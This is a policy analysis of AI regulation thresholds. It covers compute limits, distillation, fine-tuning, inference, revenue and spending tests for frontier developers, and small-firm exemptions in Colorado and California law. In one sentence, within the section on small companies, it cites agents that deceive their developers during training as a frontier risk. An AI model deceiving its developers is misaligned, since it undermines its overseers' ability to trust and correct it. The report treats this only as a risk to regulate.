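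Past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. It also finds that the gains depend on scale: at 10^16 operations, ten years of progress may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. This is some reason to doubt that tiny training runs will soon produce dangerous models, but it gives little reassurance about DeepSeek-V3, which took hundreds of millions of times more compute than 10^16 operations.

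DeepSeek reports that the base version of its 2026 model V4.1-Flash, before post-training, is comparable to V4-Pro's base version in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and scores 5 to 10 percent better on tests that the company had held back. V4.1-Flash followed V4-Pro within months and, by the estimates above, took less than half the compute. The comparison rests on DeepSeek's own tests. The company credits better training data as well as better design, but the distinction hardly matters for a compute threshold, because both let a developer do more with the same number of operations.

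### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Because those outputs contain answers that are already worked out, the student can pick up abilities that would have taken much more training to develop from ordinary text. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, since a smaller model is faster and cheaper to run.

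DeepSeek made V4 partly by distillation. It first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. These teachers came from the same project, but a student can also learn from a much larger model. Epoch AI asks in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) whether the student's compute total should then include the teacher's training. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much compute distillation saves, so its effect is harder to quantify than those of the other trends.

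An invented example shows the accounting problem. A teacher model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train has 100 billion active parameters and writes one trillion tokens of training text for a student model. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so producing the text takes 2 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of what went into training the teacher. EU guidelines count the operations used to write the text towards the student's total if the text is private. On a plain reading of the American state laws, the teacher's training counts only towards the teacher's total.

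A company that made both the teacher and the student would still be a frontier developer because of the teacher, although the student would not be a frontier model. If a different company made the student, that company could be outside the American laws altogether.

### Fine-tuning and the EU's one-third rule

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually with far less compute than the original run. It used to change a model's abilities only modestly. Until around September 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training, according to Epoch AI. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more effective. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

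Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. A developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer can reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough, and it varies between tests.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a more recent example. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai improved the model's coding and agentic abilities solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. The model had also become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Z.ai delayed releasing the weights to test its safety. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

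When a developer fine-tunes its own model, both the EU and California add the extra compute to the model's total. But in the EU, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For GLM-5, a third of the pre-training compute is about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

The one-third rule is simple to apply, and it spares the many businesses that adapt a model to their own documents or customers. But it measures effort, and the new post-training methods get large results from little effort. In Epoch AI's illustration, post-training costs $2 million, a tenth of the $20 million spent on pre-training, and makes the model as capable as one with ten times the pre-training. A second company could do that post-training, stay well below one-third, and not become a provider. Epoch AI's notes on its list of large models mention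 an earlier idea, under which a fine-tuned version would count separately only if it significantly changed the original's level of risk. That test would follow the danger more closely but be much harder to apply.

### Inference compute

Inference compute is what a trained model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, and it can also try a problem several times and choose the best attempt. Both methods improve its results without further training, but each further gain takes more compute than the last. In the model Ellis-Mohr and colleagues develop, each equal increase in accuracy requires multiplying the compute.

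Ansari argues that inference is the clearest gap in today's thresholds, because the laws attach no duty to it. In his hypothetical example, a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model that thinks for longer. DeepSeek reports a smaller reduction. V4-Flash used about a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training compute and got comparable results on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget, but it still knew fewer facts and trailed on the most difficult agentic tasks.

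A single long task uses far less compute than training. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt at the simulated company network. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is roughly 10^19 operations, about a millionth of its pre-training compute, and AISI put the price at $1.19. An inference threshold would therefore have to be far lower than a training threshold, or count many tasks together, and it would cover a lot of harmless use.

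Developers may also learn to split one training run across many smaller sites, which would leave the total compute unchanged but make that total harder for outsiders to notice or check.

### Did GPT-5 fall below 10^26?

These trends have affected leading American companies too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. Every previous numbered model in the series had used more than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training if the old trend had continued. Epoch AI attributes the drop to pressure on OpenAI to release quickly, and to its finding that it could get more from post-training a smaller model.

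It is unclear whether GPT-5 used less than 10^26, the American threshold. According to Epoch AI's article, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but the article gives no total for GPT-5, and the estimate for GPT-4.5 has changed. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25, which would put GPT-5 below the threshold too. By May 2026, according to the CSIS count, Epoch AI's data showed GPT-4.5 above 10^26, so GPT-5 could be on either side.

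Even so, GPT-5 is unlikely to be far above the threshold. If OpenAI got anything like the tenfold saving in Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-5 would have reached 10^26 operations only if GPT-4.5 had used nearly 10^27, about twice as many as the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. A figure below 10^26 is therefore plausible, but only OpenAI can confirm it.

OpenAI would be a frontier developer whether or not GPT-5 was above the 10^26 threshold, as long as GPT-4.5 was. But the state laws require transparency reports and risk assessments for frontier models. If GPT-5 was below the threshold, the company's best model at the time would not have qualified as a frontier model, even though the model it replaced did. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5.

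### Biological models

Some specialised models are outside these laws for a different reason. A biological model learns from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, and scientists use such models to predict what a protein will do or to design a new one. These models remain popular. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model, while slightly more acknowledged using specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

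The laws exclude most narrow models by definition. California, New York and Illinois cover only foundation models, which must be general, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models have a similar requirement. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that a model built exclusively for a narrow task, such as playing chess or transcribing speech, does not qualify as general-purpose even if its compute is above the indicative threshold. A model that only reads and writes protein sequences would probably be excluded for the same reason, however much compute was used to train it.

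Most biological models would fall below the compute thresholds. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 operations in mid-2025, it found none in biology. A hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens would take 3 × 10^23 operations to train, or 0.3 percent of the American threshold of 10^26.

Executive Order 14110, now revoked, dealt with both problems. It set a separate biological threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower than the general one, which applied whether or not a model could do anything else. The hypothetical model would have exceeded that threshold threefold, and its developer would have had to report it. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act kept the order's general threshold of 10^26 but have no equivalent of the biological one.

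This looks like a coverage gap, because help with biological weapons is one of the catastrophic risks the state laws list. Its size depends on how much a specialised model would help someone who lacked the skills to use it, which compute figures do not measure. A language model may be more useful to a beginner, but it could also make the specialised tools easier to use. In that case, a law that covered only the language model would miss part of the risk.

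### Could the thresholds cover too many models?

The same thresholds may cover more models than regulators can handle. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release, and divided that compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

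| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the same spring, gave a similar forecast of about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. In its conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, the forecast was about 10 by 2027.

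So far the known numbers are much lower. CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 as of May 2026. It counted about eighteen above 10^25, while Kumar and Manning had started from about 30 a year earlier. The true number cannot have fallen, since a model's training compute does not shrink after release, so the counts differ because of what they include. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models included eight with no numerical compute estimate, among them o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch judged that these were above 10^25 based on their performance and their developers' resources.

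Part of the shortfall is probably real, because companies put their effort into post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Secrecy must also account for some of it. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings in 2026 was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Yet spending has kept rising, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about twenty times what it thinks Grok 4 cost to train. Much of that money goes on serving customers, but it is hard to believe that nobody has trained a model with more compute than Grok 4. The forecasts could still prove right, but the public count is now too incomplete to test them.

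A threshold that covers many models does not necessarily cover too many. If algorithms keep improving, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2028 will be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. There would be more reason to regulate the later model for a danger that stays the same over time, such as help with a weapon. The case for raising the threshold is stronger in the EU, because the AI Act describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and a category of 165 models would not fit that description well.

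In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. The Commission now describes the threshold as "currently under review". One proposal, which Ansari (2026) discusses in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is to raise it to 10^26. On the May 2026 figures, that would cut the number of known models above the threshold from eighteen to three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is almost at the current threshold, would be at a tenth of the new one.

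### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler accept most of these problems but still argue for using compute as a first filter. A crude filter does little harm if it selects a few harmless models, since later capability tests will clear them.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objects to using training compute to filter models by risk. As Ansari summarises her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also don't account for what people decide after training, such as how to use a model and how much compute to give it when it answers. If she is right, a regulator who starts with the largest training runs will often examine the wrong models.

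The 2026 evidence supports Hooker's argument about the models that a threshold misses. A second stage of testing can clear a harmless model that the threshold selected, but it can't catch a dangerous one that the threshold missed, because models below the threshold don't reach that stage. An American filter would have missed GLM-5.2. CAISI and AISI chose to test it, though no compute threshold required them to.

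Heim and Koessler reasonably reply that new dangers tend to appear first in the most expensive models. AISI's results fit this. The open models it tested matched the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier, so a regulator watching the leading models would have had some warning of what cheaper models would soon do. AISI values this delay because it gives defenders time to prepare. But the delay was longer for most of 2025, at six to ten months, and a few months is little time to fix the world's software. A warning also places no duty on the developer of the cheaper model.

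Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds as a first filter fits the EU's law better than those of California, New York and Illinois. In the EU, exceeding the threshold creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below it if it finds other reasons for concern. In the three states, compute alone determines whether a model is a frontier model. Someone could accept Heim and Koessler's argument and still think these states have left out the second stage.

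## Which frontier developers escape a revenue or spending test?

The American frontier laws apply their developer-size tests only to companies that have passed a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois apply a $500 million revenue test to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the FRONTIER Act does the same with its revenue and spending tests. A company could spend $5 billion a year on AI, keep every model just below 10^26, and have no obligations under any of these laws. Above the compute threshold, size determines whether a developer must publish a safety framework and, in the three states, whether the Attorney General can fine it.

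No publicly known developer clearly meets the compute test but not the revenue test. The three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 operations in May 2026 came from OpenAI, which earns billions of dollars a year, and xAI, which bought the social network X in 2025 and has to count X's advertising sales toward its revenue. But the list is incomplete, and a company can train such a model without $500 million in sales. On Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $112 million, before staff, failed runs and experiments.

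### Laboratories with funding but no sales

Some investors fund AI laboratories long before they have anything to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion in September 2024 and a reported $2 billion more in April 2025, with no product on the market. At the assumed price, $3 billion would pay for more than 25 training runs of 10^26 operations. The company's training compute is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a frontier developer.

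A frontier developer with $3 billion from selling shares and no customers does not count as a large one under the states' test, because that money is not revenue. The FRONTIER Act would count what the developer spends, but it would also require more than $50 million in revenue, so spending alone would not meet its test.

A laboratory that sells nothing is likely to use its best model internally, and the state laws require the least of small developers in that situation. If the laboratory doesn't release the model, it doesn't have to produce a transparency report, so it would not have to tell the state that the model existed unless an incident occurred.

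According to the National Law Review, a legal news publication, New York's RAISE Act as first signed used a test based on the cost of compute, but Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded the legislature to replace it with California's revenue figure so that the two states would match. A cost test could have covered a laboratory without customers, because such a laboratory still pays for compute.

### The delay before revenue counts

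California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can stay in the lighter category for some time. A developer that releases its first frontier model on 1 February 2027 and sells $75 million of access each month would pass $500 million in August and end the year at $825 million. It would become a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028, eleven months after the release.

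The FRONTIER Act would react faster, because it adds up the past 36 months on the first day of every month. The same developer would meet the $50 million revenue test on 1 March 2027 and, if it had already spent $1 billion on AI, would count as large that day. After the Act's first year, the U.S. House of Representatives text gives a newly large developer 90 days to publish its framework.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a statute addresses the delay by covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who *plans* to spend that much in the current one. Plans are harder to verify than accounts, but a company about to spend $1 billion will have budgets and supply contracts that a regulator could ask to see.

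### Universities and non-profits

A revenue test is a poor way to exempt universities because it counts all their income. Harvard takes in more than $6 billion a year from tuition, grants, gifts and its endowment. If it trained a frontier model, it would, on a plain reading, be a large frontier developer under California's law, which has no university exemption. A start-up with an identical model but little revenue would not be. New York's law avoids this result by exempting academic research from its duties.

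American non-profits normally record gifts as revenue, but the frontier laws do not specify whether gifts count toward the revenue threshold. A charity that received $600 million in donations might therefore qualify as a large developer, while a start-up that raised $600 million from investors would not.

In practice, most of these institutions use too little compute to be covered. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, trained its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on about 6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 1 percent of the American threshold. Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model from Swiss public universities, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 percent of the threshold. Money is the main obstacle to larger training runs. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to a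 project led by the Allen Institute, and one run at the assumed price of $112 million would use almost four years of that funding.

### Foreign developers

The states' $500 million revenue test covers worldwide sales, so a foreign developer with little American income escapes it only if its total revenue is also low. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, would exceed the threshold on its sales in China alone.

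Z.ai was small in that sense when it prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong. According to its prospectus, it had revenue of about 312 million yuan (about $43 million) in 2024 and spent about 2.2 billion yuan (about $300 million) on research. Both figures have probably grown a good deal since. For now, the size test makes no difference to Z.ai under American law, because pre-training GLM-5 used about 7 percent of the compute threshold. The test would start to matter if Z.ai trained a model with about fifteen times as much compute.

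The FRONTIER Act is less clear about foreign companies. It counts AI spending only if a company pays or incurs it "in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese developer that pays Chinese engineers and rents Chinese data centres could therefore argue that little of its spending counts, however large the total.

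### Companies that belong to a larger group

The affiliate rules are meant to stop a large company from placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. They add together the finances of companies under the same control, so a laboratory with no outside sales still counts as large if its parent earns enough. They do not cover investors that lack control. If a cloud company owned 30 percent of a start-up and supplied most of its chips, the cloud company's revenue would probably not count towards the start-up's total.

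The federal bill appears to contain a drafting mistake. The state laws cover both direct and indirect control, but the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a parent that owns its laboratory directly. For example, a group with $80 billion in revenue might own a laboratory that has spent $3 billion on AI and sold $10 million of access. The laboratory would be a large frontier developer if the group owned it through a holding company, but would fall in the lowest tier if the group owned it directly. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could fix the problem by adding the word "directly".

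The rules also combine affiliated companies' money but not their compute. If one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues the training with another 4 × 10^25, the finished model exceeds the threshold, but each company could argue that it did not use enough compute itself to be a frontier developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try splitting themselves up, but do not think it would work for long. Courts already "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners in some cases, and labour and banking law have their own tests for treating related firms as one. Few companies can claim to be at the frontier, so an evasive restructuring would be conspicuous. That seems right for well-known laboratories, but a regulator would need the power to treat the related firms as one developer, and the compute definitions do not clearly grant that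 power.

### What the Massachusetts texts say

Massachusetts lawmakers have considered a test that would cover developers without revenue if they spend enough. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, either had more than $500 million in AI-derived revenue in the previous calendar year or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development that year. The definition still covers only developers with a model above 10^26.

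This was a House floor amendment, however, and its test is in neither chamber's main proposal. The House passed its economic development bill on 8 July 2026 without any frontier AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The Senate's committee text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178*, has such provisions, but its threshold is gross revenue above $500 million, with no spending test. A later amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added risk reports, yearly audits and independent evaluations at least every 120 days, but did not change the definition of a large developer. The Senate adopted that amendment, according to state senator Will Brownsberger's summary, *Economic Development Bill*.

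The Senate appears to have combined some of the strictest duties in any state with California's narrower trigger. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it lapses if they do not agree by 5 January 2027.

The committee text also shows that the revenue figure is meant to measure a developer's resources. It requires the attorney general to review the definition every year so that it applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory with $3 billion from investors is well-resourced by ordinary standards, but it would not meet the definition. The attorney general could only recommend a change.

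The House amendment could exclude some companies that California covers. A retailer with $10 billion in sales that trained a frontier model for its own use might have no AI-derived revenue. California would treat it as large, but the amendment would do so only if it spent more than $1 billion on AI research in a year. The amendment also does not define "AI-derived", which would be a problem for a company like xAI. Some of X's advertising revenue may depend on AI that ranks posts, and accountants could reasonably disagree about how much.

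California may also extend its AI rules to more companies through the proposed Assure Act, according to Washenko's December report, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

### Developer B under "and" and "or"

Suppose Developer B, the invented company with a model at twice the American threshold, earned its first $20 million last year. The FRONTIER Act would leave it in the lowest tier, because the test requires both revenue and spending above set figures, and B's $2 billion of spending over 36 months meets only the spending requirement. If Congress kept both figures but changed "and" to "or", B would count as large.

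The period over which a law counts spending also matters. If B spent its $2 billion evenly over three years, it spent about $667 million last year, which is below the Massachusetts amendment's $1 billion threshold, even though that test uses "or".

| Test | B, if it spent evenly | B, if $1.2 billion of its spending came last year |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Not large | Not large |
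| FRONTIER Act | Not large | Not large |
| FRONTIER Act figures joined by "or" | Large | Large |
| Massachusetts House amendment | Not large | Large |
| Sample wording from Ball and Ramakrishnan | Covered only if it plans to spend over $1 billion this year | Covered |

Protecting companies that have spent heavily but have no income to pay auditors is a weak reason to choose "and" in B's case, because a developer that can find $2 billion for chips and staff can find the money for an audit. Under an "or" test with the FRONTIER Act's numbers, a frontier developer with $51 million in revenue over three years would count as large even if it had spent only $150 million on AI. An "or" test therefore needs a higher revenue figure, like the one in the Massachusetts amendment.

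A spending test must also define what counts as spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for measuring cost and compute, intended partly to limit gaming and to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. The FRONTIER Act fits the second aim poorly because it counts spending on security and evaluation. A developer that had spent $990 million on everything else would be classified as large if it spent $10 million on safety tests. The EU's compute guidelines, by contrast, let developers exclude safety testing from the total.

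### The case for regulating the company

The laws described so far use money to narrow a compute test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base coverage mainly on the company, so a developer with a large enough AI budget would be covered however much compute went into any one model. This would cover the company that spends $5 billion a year and keeps each model just below 10^26.

They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. A company might guard its model weights well but let a foreign government steal the algorithm used to train them. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. Rules based on a model's properties would miss all of these.

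Several models together can also create risks. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together, and a law that covers only the stronger model would miss this risk. The paper also warns about dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel, none of which took much compute to train.

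A company is also easier to define than a model. Developers often fine-tune, combine and update models, so a law that requires a report on each "new" model has to specify how much change makes a model new. A law aimed at the company can instead require regular reports on whatever it is training, storing or offering. Lawmakers would not need to decide whether compute from failed runs counts, or how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Financial regulation takes a similar approach. Regulators supervise the bank because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas they approve each drug because a drug stays much the same once it has left the factory.

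This is a good argument for company-wide *duties*, and the state laws already reflect part of it by requiring frameworks that cover internal use, governance and the security of unreleased weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan call combining a compute trigger with company-wide duties a possible intermediate step. The argument is weaker for a money *trigger*, because a company with a modest budget can also lose an algorithm to thieves or fail to vet its staff, and it may have fewer people working on security.

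### What if a small company releases a dangerous model?

Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about evasion. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the largest companies will not cover those models. They reply that such a rule would still be necessary, because the most advanced developers would keep creating risks that others do not, such as agents that deceive their developers during training. They add that society would need to understand the strongest systems to prepare for cheaper ones.

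For the remaining risks, they suggest that lawmakers could write a separate company-based rule if a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous systems. If the systems spread further, governments might restrict who could possess or use them, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They have more confidence in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the systems themselves.

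The reply works better for some small companies than for others. B's model is as capable as A's, so B is at the frontier by any sensible definition, and the only problem is that a spending test may miss it. Their own paper suggests covering any developer that has either trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or spent a certain amount, which would give B the full duties.

The paper's spending test would not cover a developer like Z.ai, which reported research spending of about $300 million for 2024. When the paper came out in 2025, the spread of dangerous abilities to cheaper models was mostly a prediction. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has since matched the hacking ability of a leading closed model four months older. That is well short of a cheap biological weapon, the danger the paper addresses, but it makes closing the gap more urgent.

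They also expect a spending figure to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since companies change more slowly than models. This is plausible if the aim is to identify the biggest developers. For covering a particular danger, a spending figure may become outdated faster than a compute threshold, because the dangerous capability comes to require less compute and each unit of compute also gets cheaper. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to develop today, the compute it requires halves every year, and the price of compute falls by 30 percent a year. The same capability would cost $350 million after one year and about $120 million after two, and a $1 billion spending test would no longer cover a company that developed only that capability.

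## What happens when small companies are exempt from rules on everyday AI?

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money, so in the frontier laws a developer's size has at least some connection with the danger. That connection is weaker for software that screens tenants or job applicants. A letting agency with 12 employees can subscribe to it, and an applicant who is wrongly rejected loses the same flat as if the agency had 12,000. Much the same is true of lending, chatbots and fake images. Lawmakers have still put size tests into some of the rules on these uses, mostly to spare small firms the paperwork.

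How much a small firm gains depends on the kind of relief. A full exemption removes every duty, and a partial one removes some. A lighter duty lets the firm meet a simpler version of the same requirement, while a lower fine leaves the duties unchanged but makes breaking them cheaper.

### Colorado's partial exemption

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to adopt a broad law on AI used in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, loans and health care. As passed, the Colorado AI Act (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) covered "high-risk" systems, which make such decisions or are a substantial factor in them. Its main aim was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully treats people differently because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability.

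Every deployer had to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination and tell them before using the system on them. After an unfavourable decision, it had to give the person the main reasons, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

Larger deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and check it for discrimination every year, and describe their systems on their websites. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees was exempt from all of these duties if it met further conditions. It could not train the system on its own data, and it could use the system only for purposes the developer had intended. If the developer had supplied an adequate impact assessment, the deployer had to make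 it available to consumers. The system also had to be one that "continues learning" from other sources of data. Read literally, that condition excludes systems that have stopped learning, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

The 12-person letting agency would therefore have had to report any discrimination it discovered, but not to look for it. This is the exemption's main weakness. The exemption was otherwise fairly narrow, since an applicant the agency turned down would still have received a notice, reasons and a chance to appeal.

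The exemption applied only to deployers, so a two-person start-up that sold a screening tool owed the same duties as a large software company. The Act made a smaller allowance for deployers with 50 or more employees, whose risk programme only had to be reasonable for the firm's size and complexity. A sliding standard like this avoids the sudden jump in duties that the exemption created at the fiftieth employee. To remain exempt, a firm had to stay below 50 employees for as long as it used the system.

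### Delays, a lawsuit and a new law

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025. But they postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor convened a working group in autumn 2025, and it released a proposal on 17 March 2026.

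On 9 April xAI sued to block the Act. It argued that designing an AI model is protected speech and that the Act would compel it to redesign its product around Colorado's views on fairness, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). On 24 April the federal government moved to join the suit, the first time it had done so against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the Act required companies to prevent even unintentional disparities between groups but excused some discrimination meant to advance diversity. In these accounts, neither xAI nor the government based its case on the exemption for small firms.

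The court suspended enforcement on 27 April, after Colorado's attorney general joined xAI in asking for the pause, and it settled none of the constitutional questions. A commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation therefore overstates the outcome when it counts the suspension as the first victory for the federal task force against state AI laws.

The replacement bill, SB 26-189, appeared on 1 May and passed the House on 9 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, told CBS News (2026) that the 2024 version had been "pretty aggressive".

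The lawsuit probably explains some of the legislature's speed, but less of the law's content. The working group had published its framework more than three weeks before xAI sued, and the legislature adopted it largely intact, according to the National Law Review. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's suit could still delay it, though the change in the law has since removed the provisions that many of xAI's claims targeted.

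Colorado never enforced the 2024 Act, so nobody knows how many firms would have used the exemption or how it would have affected applicants.

### What became of the exemption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to anyone doing business in the state who uses automated technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision, regardless of their staff size, revenue or number of users. The law therefore covers small firms, but the legislature also repealed most of the duties from which they had been exempt.

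| Deployer's duty | 2024 Act, 50 or more employees | 2024 Act, exempt small firms | 2026 law, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk programme, impact assessments and annual check | Yes | No | No |
| Website statement about the systems in use | Yes | No | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
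| Chance to correct data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records of compliance for three years | Impact assessments only | No | Yes |

The letting agency's main new duty is record-keeping, but it no longer owes a duty of care under this law. A company with 5,000 employees gains much more from the change. Legislators ended the difference between large and small deployers mostly by reducing the duties of large ones to the level of small ones. Deployers of both sizes remain liable under Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law.

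Size may still matter when the attorney general decides what is "commercially reasonable". In *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to a draft rule that would bar subordinates of the original decision-maker from acting as the human reviewer. Crenshaw argues that small firms with few staff would find this difficult. In a three-person agency whose owner makes the decisions, both employees are subordinates, so the agency would need a reviewer from outside. Crenshaw also warns that small businesses might give up AI tools or leave Colorado, but offers no figures. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) lists questions for public comment on vendors, developers and the meaning of "materially influence", but none about firm size.

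The rule covers everyone, but only the attorney general can enforce it. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, though until 2030 most offenders first get 60 days to fix the problem. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little staff time, the department will probably rely on complaints, and small deployers may face little enforcement.

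The remaining exemptions depend on the activity. The law largely exempts health-care providers and insurers that other rules already cover, except when they act as employers. It also exempts advertising and fraud prevention. General-purpose chatbots are exempt if nobody intends them to be used for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid it. An agency that pasted applications into such a chatbot and asked for a ranking would probably lose this exemption, because it would intend to use the chatbot for a consequential decision.

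### Counting users instead of staff

A company's headcount is a poor guide to how many people its digital product affects. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, reportedly had about 40 employees in 2023, when more than 15 million people had joined its online community. An exemption for companies with fewer than 50 employees would have covered it.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, bases its threshold on the number of users instead. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. The company must offer a free tool for checking whether its system made or altered an image, video or audio recording. It must also embed hidden data in its output that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and let users add a visible label. The penalty is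 $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to 2 August 2026.

A company with fewer than one million users is exempt from all the duties. The threshold makes sense if the aim is to label most of the synthetic media in circulation. It works less well against deliberate deception, since someone who wants an unmarked fake can choose a generator below the threshold, and one convincing fake can reach millions of people through social media. The EU's AI Act has a similar marking duty with no user threshold.

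The 2025 amendment partly closes the gap. From 2027, websites that offer generative systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the hidden data. On a plain reading, this includes systems with few users, so the duty falls on the host instead of the small developer.

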